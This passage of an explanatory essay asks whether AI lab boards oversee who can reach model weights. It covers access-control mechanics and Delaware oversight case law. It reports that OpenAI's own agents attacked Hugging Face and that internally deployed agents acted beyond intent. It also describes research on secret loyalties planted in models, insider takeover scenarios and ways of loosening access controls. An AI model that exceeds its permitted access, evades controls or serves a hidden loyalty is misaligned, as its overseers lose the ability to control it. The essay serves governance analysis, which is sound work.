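# Do the boards of AI labs control who can reach model weights and infrastructure?

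## Who decides, day to day, who can reach a model's weights?

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build large AI models. Training a model produces an enormous set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Every lab therefore has to decide which people and programs can reach the weights and the infrastructure around them, meaning the computers, storage, code and account systems it uses to train and run its models. Executives, security staff and engineers make most of these decisions, and some are automated in software.

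In an ordinary company, executives answer to a board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and often hands particular subjects to small committees of directors. Anthropic and OpenAI have added to this structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust with no financial stake in the company elects a majority of its board. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, whose board has a Safety and Security Committee. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are part of listed companies with conventional boards. Directors meet a limited number of times a year and work largely from papers that management prepares. They don't personally add people to the list of users with access to the weights, so whether they control that list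 depends on which decisions reach them.

### What weights are and where they sit

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good enough. The finished weights can be copied for far less than it cost to produce them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and notes that the weights of such models take up terabytes of storage. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the file. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

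A model's weights are held in several places at once. Storage systems hold the finished weights and the intermediate copies that engineers save during training. Training clusters, which are thousands of linked chips, load the weights and rewrite them. Inference servers load them to answer users. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* summarises a post in which OpenAI explained that these servers have to be reachable online to be useful, which also makes them a target. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on protecting AI labs, mentioned that weights are also on researchers' laptops, though she expected labs to scale that back. Each of these places has its own access settings, so no single permission covers all access to the weights.

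The risk also depends on whether a person can read the weights or change them. Someone who can read the weights can copy them, and the lab cannot recover the copy. Whoever has the copy can also train away the lab's safety behaviour, as Thiergart pointed out. Someone who can change the weights can cause harm without copying them, through what the altered model does for everyone else who uses it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for legislation, classifies both unauthorized copying and malicious modification of weights as critical safety incidents.

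Running a model is a smaller power than holding its weights, because the lab can cut off access. In an incident at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. This ended the contractors' access because nobody had taken any weights; closing the route would have achieved very little if they had copied them.

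Running a model can still be dangerous if the usual safeguards are off, as the filters against biological misuse were for about two weeks of that episode. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it was building controls to keep its own employees from accidentally running AI agents with weakened protections. But most work with a model doesn't require free access to its weights, as RAND observed in 2024. This is why a lab can let thousands of people run a model while only a few can read the weights.

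### Policies, rules, grants and emergencies

Giving someone access to a model's weights involves four kinds of decision, which differ a good deal in how long they last and how many people they affect.

An **access policy** is the written rule on which kinds of people or systems may reach what, and under which conditions. For example, a policy might allow only engineers on the inference team to read the weights of an unreleased model, for one day at a time and with the approval of two colleagues. An **access rule** is the technical setting that applies the policy. In this example, it would be a few lines of configuration that name the inference team, set the expiry at 24 hours and list the people who may approve access. An **access grant** is permission for one person or system, for a limited time or indefinitely. **Emergency access** lets engineers bypass the usual approvals for urgent repairs,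 such as when a service fails at night while the approvers are asleep. Typically the system lets the engineer in at once and records the access for someone to review later.

In most technology companies, executives and the head of security set the access policy, infrastructure or security engineers write the access rules, colleagues or a manager approve requests for access, and whoever is on call uses emergency access. The labs don't publish a full account of how they divide this work. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to model a generic frontier lab, and had to assign responsibility for setting policies and permissions jointly to the safety team, the leadership, and the platform and security staff.

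Software also helps decide who gets access. In 2024, OpenAI described an in-house system called AccessManager, which gives researchers time-limited access to only what they need, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. OpenAI had GPT-4 suggest which role a person should request, and humans checked the suggestion. Software can also be given access. Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Mythos Preview, that it occasionally gives the model relatively sensitive internal access, but not permission to manage access controls.

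Administrative rights, the last of these permissions, differ from the others because they let the holder change access rules, settings and logs, and so give themselves or others access. An administrator who has no permission to read the weights today may be able to grant it to themselves quickly.

Grants also differ in how they end. Standing access lasts until someone remembers to remove it, so it outlives job changes and finished projects, and a stolen password for such an account is especially valuable to a thief. Temporary access expires automatically. Anthropic requires its most privileged cloud accounts to re-authenticate every hour. This shortens the time a thief can use a stolen session, but it doesn't make the access temporary, because an employee who is entitled to the account can log in again.

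Multi-party authorization, which requires another person to approve an action before it can be completed, is the main safeguard against an insider acting alone. Its strength depends on who is allowed to give that approval, which is set by an access rule.

### One request, and one change to the rule

In this example, an invented lab has an unreleased model whose weights fill two terabytes. Four senior engineers form the approver group, and the system caps data leaving the environment at 10 megabytes a second. In the table, "by default" means without any special duty to report to the board.

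| Date | What happens | Kind of decision | Does a director learn of it by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The head of security, with the chief executive's agreement, issues the policy: one day at a time, two approvals | Access policy | Possibly, in a summary of security policy |
| 14 January | An infrastructure engineer turns the policy into settings and enters the four approvers | Access rule | No |
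| 3 March, 09:00 | An engineer asks for 24 hours of read access to the weights, to trace a fault | Request for an access grant | No |
| 3 March, 09:20 | Two of the four approve; the system opens access and logs it | Access grant | No |
| 4 March, 09:20 | The access expires | End of the grant | No |
| 3 April | An administrator, tired of complaints about slow approvals, adds 36 people to the approver group | Access rule | No |

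There was little wrong with how access was handled in March. The engineer had a reason, two people reviewed it, and the permission expired. Even a dishonest engineer would have had trouble copying out the whole file, because at 10 megabytes a second only about 864 gigabytes can leave in 24 hours, less than half of it. If the fault had stopped the service at three in the morning, the engineer on call would have used emergency access and the approvers would have read about it later that morning. It would make no sense to bring any of these decisions to a board.

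The change in April is even harder to notice. Nobody gains access that day and no data moves, so a monitor that watches for strange downloads has nothing to flag. But the number of possible pairs of approvers rises from six to 780, and an engineer with a bad reason for wanting access needs to find only one pair that is careless, friendly or complicit. The written policy still requires two approvals, so a director who reads it in January and again in May will assume that the protection has not changed.

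This administrator meant well, but another might add two accounts he controls to the approver list, reduce the number of required approvals to one, or lift the cap on outgoing data, which is also just a setting. The person who can edit the approver list therefore matters more than anyone on it. An approver can grant only the request in front of her, and only if a colleague agrees, while the editor decides who reviews every later request until somebody notices. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* says that AccessManager requires approval by several people only if the policy for the role does, so whoever writes that policy decides whether a second person is involved.

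The obvious remedy is to require multi-party authorization for changes to the rule as well, and labs do some of this. According to Maginative's summary, OpenAI requires several approvals for changes to its infrastructure. Anthropic has humans review code before it enters the shared codebase. Where it thinks them appropriate, it also runs automatic tests to check that new infrastructure code preserves security properties, for instance that two machines that should not be able to connect to each other still cannot. Such a review would probably have caught the two fake accounts. It is less clear that it would have stopped the 36 new approvers, since each is a real employee and the administrator had an honest reason. The remedy also leaves the same problem one level up, because somebody can edit the list of people who approve edits. At the top of any such system is a small group whose actions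 the software does not require anyone else to approve. Whether anyone outside the group hears about those actions depends on how the company arranges its reporting.

When OpenAI's monitoring of AI agents detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). These teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI's account does not mention board directors.

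### What labs report having in place

Since 2024, people have measured lab security against five levels proposed in a RAND report that drew on interviews with 32 experts. Each level is defined by the attackers a lab should be able to stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insider threats, SL4 most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and working on SL3. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3, with some individual measures at SL4. Both are outside estimates, and Thiergart stressed that no lab publicly states its level.

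The labs list their controls. Anthropic had named two-party authorization among its protections for weights by May 2025, and its April 2026 report gives more detail. A second employee must approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources. Only approved devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and only approved software runs on employees' machines. Cloud settings block anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Limits on outgoing bandwidth slow the copying of very large files. Central logs feed automated detection of odd behaviour, and Anthropic plans to extend this monitoring to fuller records of what human and AI insiders do, under its published *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

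OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists fewer controls. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, multi-party approval and detailed logging. Under the framework, OpenAI also regularly reviews the controls on who can reach the weights through software interfaces, screens its personnel and watches for anomalous activity. The provisioning of access "may be monitored and logged", which does not commit OpenAI to doing so every time. In August 2026, after its own AI agents had attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI reported that it had reconfigured its research environments to reduce standing privileges and was improving its collection of security logs. This suggests that before the summer there were more standing privileges than OpenAI now thinks wise.

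Neither list includes a route for emergency access. We can infer little from this, because both companies present their lists as partial and a service on this scale could hardly operate without one.

Anthropic says its protections for model weights are aimed at non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". Sophisticated insiders are out of scope because stopping them would take more security than the company has so far achieved. The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because it covers any insider, whatever their skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The engineer in the invented example would qualify because she can file the request, and the controls are not meant to stop her if she is determined. SL3 is supposed to cover insider threats, so the outside estimates look generous on this point.

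The same exclusion appears in an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, as quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical forum post. The stated ambition has since changed. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 version recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4 as the standard. This is a recommendation for what labs should achieve, while the April report describes Anthropic's position at the time. The mention of the chief executive matters because executives are insiders too, whose motives could extend to seizing power with the model's help, and they have authority over the people who administer the rules.

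Carlucci and colleagues reviewed the labs' published frameworks and risk reports, along with the laws that bind the labs, to identify who exercises each control and how that person or system learns whether it is working. They found many enforcement measures, such as access controls, isolated environments for running code, monitoring, and code review, but no named owner for the access policy itself. Their analysis lists neither an owner nor a feedback channel for the policy on what a deployed AI model may reach inside the company, including how that reach may grow over time. They report the same gap for access control in general, where public documents describe the mechanism but do not identify who writes the policy it enforces.

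Carlucci and colleagues also say that when nobody maintains a policy, exceptions tend to accumulate over weeks and months. Each is reasonable when someone makes it, but they all favor convenience, and reviewers who look at one change at a time never see the combined effect. The 36 new approvers are an exception of this sort. Because the researchers worked from documents and did not observe any lab, they cannot say whether this is happening anywhere. They acknowledge that the missing owners may exist but not be named in published documents, which seems likely, since somebody must have written the settings.

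## Why would it matter whether directors see those decisions?

The case for involving directors is about the few people at the top of the access system rather than about routine requests. It runs as follows:

1. A very capable AI model greatly increases what a few people can do without anyone else's help.
2. The people in charge of access to the model can exempt themselves from the controls.
3. The staff who might notice depend on these people for their pay and position.
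4. So an effective check has to come from someone whom these people do not command.

The conclusion does not specify who that someone is. It could be a board of directors, but an outside panel or a government agency might also serve.

### What a few people could do with such a model

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar defend the first premise at length in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought, a research group in Oxford, published in April 2025. They start by observing that even a dictator needs soldiers who follow orders and officials who turn up to work, and that some of them may refuse. They argue that if AI systems could do this work, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate, and a very small group could attempt a coup even in an established democracy.

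"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them personally. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves that person when it matters. Or a few people could get exclusive access to a model that is far better than any other at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. A chief executive could get that access without breaking in, by asking for it on grounds of security or productivity. A careful lab has the same reasons for restricting an unreleased model to a small team.

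Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a similar warning in the same month. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) discusses internal deployment, which means making an AI system available only inside the organisation that developed it. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model. They may intend to misuse it from the start, or they may begin with legitimate work and drift into misuse. Ordinary corporate wrongdoing needs intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, but this group could have the model write persuasive material, find people's psychological weak points and plan the operation. Drawing on Davidson's work, the paper suggests that such a group might then hack into automated military systems, develop weapons in secret, or paralyse a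 government's defenders before they could organise.

All these routes require computing power as well as a model. Planting a secret loyalty usually means training the model further, and running many copies at once takes a large share of a cluster. Whoever allocates the lab's chips could divert some to a private project under an innocent name. Checking only who can access the weights would not reveal this.

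It is hard to say how far the first premise holds today. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, so it is not new for insiders to have a better model than everyone else. Apollo's follow-up, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), reports that the companies now acknowledge having tens of thousands of AI agents at work internally at any time, and that the agents' total running time far exceeds the hours their human staff work. A lab's leaders therefore do have a very large AI workforce at their disposal, but nobody has shown that it could help them overpower a state.

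The gap between insiders and outsiders might also widen quickly if AI speeds up AI research. In a rough calculation, Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, so the same performance takes a third of the computing power a year later. If AI assistance raised the yearly factor from 3 to 9, a lab would make a year's worth of ordinary progress in six months, since 9^0.5 = 3. Directors who meet every three months would then find six months' worth of ordinary progress at each meeting. The factor of 9 is illustrative, but even a smaller acceleration would make a quarterly report on access go out of date sooner.

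### Could insiders exempt themselves, and would anyone object?

The second premise is true almost by definition for administrators, but it is less obvious for executives. A chief executive may have no administrative rights, and giving them to himself would look odd in the logs. But he can, without breaking any company procedure, tell the head of security that a new model is too sensitive for the usual group of users and ask for a separate environment with its own approvers.

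Stix and colleagues note that a lab might, for example, give access to a new model only to its chief executive, senior executives and board, only to the executives, or only to the chief executive. They have no evidence on which labs, if any, do this. Whether a rule that limits a model to five people is prudent or alarming depends on who the five are and whether anyone else can see what they do with it.

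An episode at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggests how small a change in a leader's favour may be. In early 2025, someone there added an instruction to Grok 3's system prompt, the standing text that guides a model's answers. According to reports that an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed, the instruction was to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Stix and colleagues mention this as a loose parallel to an employee instructing an internal model to act in the employee's own interest. The episode is not evidence of a power grab, and it does not establish that Musk asked for the change. But Grok was a public product with many users who might notice something odd, and a similar change to an internal model used by five people would be less likely to be noticed.

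The third premise, that staff depend on the people they would have to challenge, seems too strong. Good AI researchers can find another job within weeks, so a threat to their position may not frighten them much, and they can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. But they have to know about the problem first, and when access is very narrow, the few who know have usually signed confidentiality agreements and owe their place in the group to the person they would be reporting.

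AI agents may also reduce the number of people who could object. Apollo's researchers use "handoff" for the process in which companies delegate more and more of their AI research to agents until no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorizes it. An engineer told to switch off logging for one project will probably ask why, while an agent may just do it. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend that labs train their research models to refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a secret loyalty.

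A version of the model without training to refuse harmful requests would be especially valuable to someone with bad intentions. Labs keep such versions for research and call them "helpful-only" models because they comply with any request. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists them among the typical differences between what a lab runs internally and what it sells. If the model's refusals are supposed to make up for the loss of human colleagues who might refuse, then permission to use a helpful-only model is one of the most sensitive permissions a lab can grant.

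### The limits that the two groups propose

Davidson and his co-authors want security that holds up against senior executives as well as outsiders, in particular to stop unauthorised access to models without safeguards. (Anthropic similarly recommends that controls should bind even a chief executive.) They also ask labs to audit their models for secret loyalties, by examining the training data and code as well as the finished model, and to share information about how they use their computing power. Finally, they recommend sharing a model's capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access to them.

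Apollo's proposals are closer to ordinary company procedure. Stix and colleagues want a written internal usage policy for each highly capable model, giving full access to selected and possibly security-cleared staff, and little or none to teams such as sales. The policy would also cover AI systems that use the model, and access would narrow as models become more capable. They take one precedent from American chemicals regulation, which requires a manufacturer that wants to test-market a new substance to tell the regulator the maximum number of people who will receive it or be exposed to it. For the most dangerous uses, they suggest borrowing from the dual-control systems for nuclear weapons. They would also require monitoring whenever an employee runs large training jobs on a model.

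Two new bodies would administer all this. An Internal Deployment Team of staff members would test each model before anyone in the company uses it and apply the restrictions. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would decide whether to deploy the model, write the usage policy and regularly audit who has access, especially after a near miss. It could also review usage daily, using dashboards and automatic alerts.

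The overseeing board that Stix and colleagues propose is a panel of independent experts rather than a board of directors. The company would appoint the panel, or government officials would fill the role if a model raised national security concerns. Directors could hardly review usage every day, but unlike a panel of experts, they can dismiss the chief executive. The proposal would be stronger if the panel monitored usage and had the right to report its findings straight to the directors.

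### Theft, misuse by leaders, and slow loosening

The insider argument mainly concerns leaders, but access decisions can also go wrong if an employee steals a model or if the rules weaken over time without anyone intending harm. A board is more useful against some of these problems than others.

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), models in internal use increase the traditional insider threat, though stealing one is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a model that is already on sale. Managers want to stop an employee from stealing a model as much as directors do, because they have spent heavily on it and don't want a competitor to have it. A board would also be too slow to stop the theft, since a thief could copy out all the weights in under three days even with the invented lab's cap on outgoing data. The natural check is a security team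 with good monitoring, and the directors' part is to ask whether the team has what it needs and whether anyone has tested its work.

The security team can't be relied on to stop misuse by the company's leaders, because it reports to them. Its head can object, but the chief executive can overrule or replace her. The directors are the natural check because they are the only people inside the company with formal authority over him. To act as one, they need information that doesn't pass through the chief executive's office, since he is unlikely to report his own misuse. They also need to be asked before a few kinds of changes are made, because directors who learn in June that the chief executive switched off the logs in March can dismiss him but can't undo what he did in between.

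A secret loyalty falls between the two. Either a rogue engineer or an executive could plant one, as Stix and colleagues point out, and it might then persist from one generation of models to the next. The security team can catch the engineer in the usual way. If an executive ordered it, somebody who doesn't answer to the executives would have to commission the audit of the training data and code.

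The slow loosening of rules is the least dramatic of these harms and probably the most common. Competitive pressure gives a lab a reason for every exception, and the managers who approve exceptions benefit from the faster work. Customers and researchers often notice when a public product gets worse. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that internal use produces no such signals, so outsiders can't reliably tell whether a lab follows its stated safety protocols. Stix and colleagues add that a lab has weaker commercial incentives to make a model safe for its own staff than for customers.

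Access controls loosen over months, slowly enough for a board to notice at its regular meetings. Directors who saw that the number of approvers had gone from four to 40 between January and May could ask why without any technical knowledge. But they may be under the same pressure as the managers. A board that thinks the first lab to build a much more capable model will take most of the market might decide that speed is worth the risk of having 40 approvers, but it would at least be making that choice knowingly.

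Directors are therefore the natural check on a lab's leaders. They are also a reasonable check on loosening access controls, provided they have some reason to care about more than beating competitors. They are mostly a backstop against theft.

### Are directors a risk themselves?

The people who appoint directors can choose friends, and a chief executive with enough support from staff or investors can remove directors who oppose him. Stix and colleagues concede that an outside board is fallible because others may have the authority to disband or overrule it, and they give OpenAI's former board as an example. Directors can also be complicit if they share exclusive access with the executives. One of the very narrow groups on Apollo's list includes the board.

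*The coup that arrived early*, a LessWrong forum post offering a critical reading of Davidson's report, argues that the institutions meant to prevent AI-enabled power grabs may inadvertently reproduce the same risks. By that argument, a small board committee with special powers over the world's most capable model could itself pose such a risk. Moving the overseers into government doesn't remove the difficulty, because Davidson and his co-authors consider heads of state and officials possible plotters alongside company executives.

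The best reply is to give directors a veto without access. A director who can refuse changes to the approver list, but can't make changes herself or use the model without safeguards, can block a power grab but not carry one out. The executives would have to deceive her or win her over, which gives their plan another way to fail.

How much this helps depends on whether the directors are independent of the chief executive and of one another. Suppose each director would go along with a bad request one time in five. If two directors must agree and they judge independently, both will go along one time in 25. But if the chief executive picked both for loyalty, whatever persuades one will probably persuade the other, and the second director adds almost no protection. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to care about who can appoint and remove directors. It would be a reason to leave directors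 out only if someone else were harder to capture, and the managers who now decide alone are not.

Outside reporting could make capture harder to hide. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that labs disclose the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of their internal models, partly in public and partly in confidential reports to regulators. A director who knows that a regulator will read the same figures will find it harder to ignore them. There is no standard procedure for such reports yet.

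Security staff might have a more practical objection to involving directors, which is the risk of leaks. An attacker who obtained the list of people who can approve access to the weights would know whom to bribe, blackmail or send fake emails to. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and directors often have other jobs and may read board papers on devices that the lab doesn't control.

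This is a good argument against sending directors the list, but they hardly need it. They need to know how many people can approve access and what positions they hold, how many can change the rules, and what has changed since the last meeting. An auditor inside the company can check this information against the actual names. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it asks labs to publish a map of their governance and a register of decisions, which would reveal governance information rather than capability information. That limits what competitors can learn. If a lab can safely publish that much, it can show its own directors somewhat more.

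### No such power grab is on record

There is no public record of a lab's leaders using privileged access to a model to seize power, or trying to. The case for concern rests on scenarios, and Stix and colleagues admit that parts of their account are speculative because so little is known about internal deployment. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, put the likelihood of the kinds of takeover he describes at 10% over the next 30 years. That estimate is an informed guess, and a reader could reasonably put the number much lower.

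The lack of reported cases is weak evidence either way. Misuse of an internal model could go unnoticed from outside, so the lack of reports shouldn't reassure anyone very much, but it doesn't support the theory either. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes 2026 as the first year with a series of real incidents in which companies lost control of AI systems to a limited extent, all of which began in internal deployment. Those incidents don't settle the question, because they involved agents doing things their companies had not intended, which is a different problem from an executive deliberately misusing a model.

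Controls that stop an executive from running a model unobserved may also help prevent the model from taking power itself. In *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of Davidson's report, one commenter argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that pursue goals of their own, to take power. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the operation and couldn't easily keep it under human control at the same time.

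The case for showing directors these decisions doesn't depend on the 10%. Someone who finds the coup scenarios far-fetched can still accept that exceptions pile up, that managers under pressure are poor judges of their own exceptions, and that outsiders can't see them. Those points are enough to justify a regular report on who can change the access rules. Requiring directors to approve some changes in advance takes more time and work, and the argument for it depends more on how likely one thinks leaders are to misuse their own access.

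## What do company boards normally approve about access to critical systems?

Most company boards approve very little about access to critical systems. Directors may approve a general security policy, or hear that an executive has approved it, and a committee may get a briefing on cyber risk once or twice a year. A lab whose directors never see an access grant is much like a bank or a software company in this respect, so it would be unfair to single it out. But directors everywhere are supposed to try in good faith to learn about the most serious risks, and some industry rules require more.

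### How Delaware law lets boards delegate

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, like most large American companies, and courts elsewhere often look to Delaware when they have no precedent of their own. Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires that a corporation's business be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". Nearly every company relies on the words "under the direction of". Boards rarely manage companies themselves, as Laster (2023) pointed out in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. A typical board meets six to ten times a year, while the chief executive and other senior officers are at the company every day.

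Section 141 also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and outside experts, if they reasonably believe the person is competent in the subject. If a lab's head of security tells a committee that only 20 people can read the weights, the directors can normally rely on that number without asking for a list of names.

A board can keep almost any decision for itself, however small, or hand it to a committee, which may have only one director. The statute doesn't reserve strategic decisions for directors and leave operational ones to others. The board can also choose the head of security itself, because officers are chosen however the bylaws or the board determine. Courts usually defer to the board's choice about what to delegate. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, describes the directors' duty as managing the corporation or overseeing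 its management, with loyalty and care.

### The duty to find out

Directors who delegate work must still oversee it. Delaware's courts have defined this duty in lawsuits that shareholders brought after something had gone badly wrong. In 1963, the state's Supreme Court held in a case about the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers that directors with no cause for suspicion didn't need "a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing. They had to respond if they learned of problems, but apparently had no duty to set up a system for reporting problems to the board.

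That changed with a case about Caremark, a health-care company whose employees had allegedly broken federal and state laws, leading to a four-year government investigation. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this, and the two sides agreed to settle. The judge only had to decide whether the settlement was fair, and he approved it, but his account of the directors' duty mattered far more. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that gives management and the board timely, accurate information about whether the company is obeying the law and how its business is doing. Directors are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure, such as never trying to set up a system.

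The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test in 2006, in *Stone v. Ritter*, and recognised two ways of failing it. Laster calls the resulting claims information-systems claims and red-flags claims. Directors face an information-systems claim if they never made a good-faith effort to set up reporting, and a red-flags claim if they deliberately ignored warnings in the reports.

Both kinds of claim are very hard to bring. The suits are derivative, meaning a shareholder sues on behalf of the company, whose board would normally decide whether to sue. A shareholder who hasn't asked the board to sue must show that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially, usually because they would probably be liable themselves. Most company charters also free directors from paying damages for negligence, even gross negligence. So the shareholder has to give specific facts from which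 a court could infer bad faith, and do so before trial, while shareholders usually still can't get the directors' emails.

#### Ice cream: *Marchand v. Barnhill*

The best-known claim to meet this standard concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a deadly outbreak of listeria in 2015. According to the complaint, its board had no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it and no procedure for managers to pass on warnings. The lower court dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated it in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a ruling by its chief justice, Strine (2019). According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court allowed the claim that the directors had failed to set up reasonable monitoring of something "mission critical", as food safety is for a company that makes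 only ice cream.

The decision let the shareholders continue their suit but did not find the directors liable. It still encouraged many similar suits, including one against Boeing's directors for allegedly failing to monitor compliance with aircraft safety rules even after two fatal crashes. A court allowed that claim to proceed in 2021.

By the same reasoning, the security of model weights is mission critical for an AI lab. But Blue Bell and Boeing were accused of failing to monitor compliance with safety regulations, whereas a lab whose weights are stolen is the victim of a crime.

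#### Software: the SolarWinds suit

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020, it discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its software updates. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The company's shares lost almost 40% of their value.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022) describes in unusual detail how little a board may hear about security. The shareholders alleged that the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the discovery of the attack, and the judge had to accept their allegations as true at that stage of the case. Two committees shared responsibility for cybersecurity. One of them heard a briefing from executives in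 February 2019 and planned another discussion for the following January, but it never took place. Neither committee reported to the full board on cybersecurity in that period.

SolarWinds had been using the password "solarwinds123" since 2017. An outsider reported it to the IT team in November 2019, but there was no sign that anyone told the directors.

The court dismissed the suit, though it agreed that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company and that the committees' conduct looked "far from ideal" in hindsight. The shareholders had not credibly alleged that SolarWinds itself broke any law, since the guidance they cited from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concerned disclosure, and the New York Stock Exchange's guide to cybersecurity was not binding. The company had at least a minimal reporting system, because two real committees were responsible for the risk and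 one had discussed it. The directors had never heard of the password, so it could not count as a red flag they had ignored. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in a short order, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023).

This part of the law gives directors an incentive not to learn about specific security problems, because a board that hears about a weak password and does nothing is in more legal danger than one that never hears of it. Deliberately staying ignorant would be bad faith, but that is hard to prove, and a cautious lawyer might advise managers to keep their security reports to the board fairly general.

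#### Fast food: officers in the McDonald's case

Even if the SolarWinds directors weren't to blame for knowing nothing about the password, perhaps the managers who should have told them were. The McDonald's case established that officers also have a duty of oversight. David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, had allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, and had harassed employees himself. He argued that only directors owe this duty. Laster rejected his argument in January 2023, because part-time directors depend on full-time managers for almost everything they know.

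An officer must therefore make a good-faith effort to gather information about his own area, and must deal with red flags there or report them upward. He may also have to speak up about a particularly egregious problem in another area. Like a director, he is liable only if he acts in bad faith.

Five weeks after the January ruling, Laster held that the shareholders had no valid claim against the directors. The board could therefore decide for itself whether to sue Fairhurst, and the shareholders hadn't asked it to. In *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023), Laster dismissed the remaining claim against him for this reason. The law firm Simpson Thacher noted in *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit on Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) that this outcome left some doubt about how much weight the January ruling carries as a precedent.

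If other courts follow Laster's ruling, a lab's head of security, assuming she is an officer, could not simply ignore an order to switch off the logs for the chief executive's private project. The duty to report "upward" is of limited help here, because her superior is usually the chief executive or someone who reports to him. But Laster also mentions reporting to the board, so she could go to the directors, and in this example she probably should.

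#### How often do suits over cybersecurity succeed?

Shareholders seldom win oversight suits, and their record on cybersecurity is worse. In its 2022 decision, the Delaware Court of Chancery observed that no Delaware court had ever held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk, as opposed to the company's own lawbreaking. It discussed an earlier data breach suit against the directors of the hotel company Marriott, which a court had dismissed in 2021. Both judges took cybersecurity seriously as a subject for boards but found it hard to blame directors for a crime that outsiders had committed against the company.

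Suppose thieves copied a lab's weights after an administrator had added 36 people to the list of approvers, as in the earlier example. Shareholders would need to show that the directors knew of the problem and deliberately ignored it, or had made no real effort to learn about security. A single briefing to a working committee would probably be enough to defeat their claim. They would have a better case if an executive had misused his own access, because the wrongdoer would then be part of the company. Their case would also be stronger if the lab had broken the law, and state laws on frontier AI now create some duties that a lab could breach.

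Delaware law requires a lab's directors to have some way of learning about serious security risks. It doesn't require them to approve an access policy or to know how many people can change the access rules. As the SolarWinds case shows, a board can meet the legal minimum and still know very little, so meeting it is weak evidence that the board oversees access well.

### A stricter rule for banks and insurers

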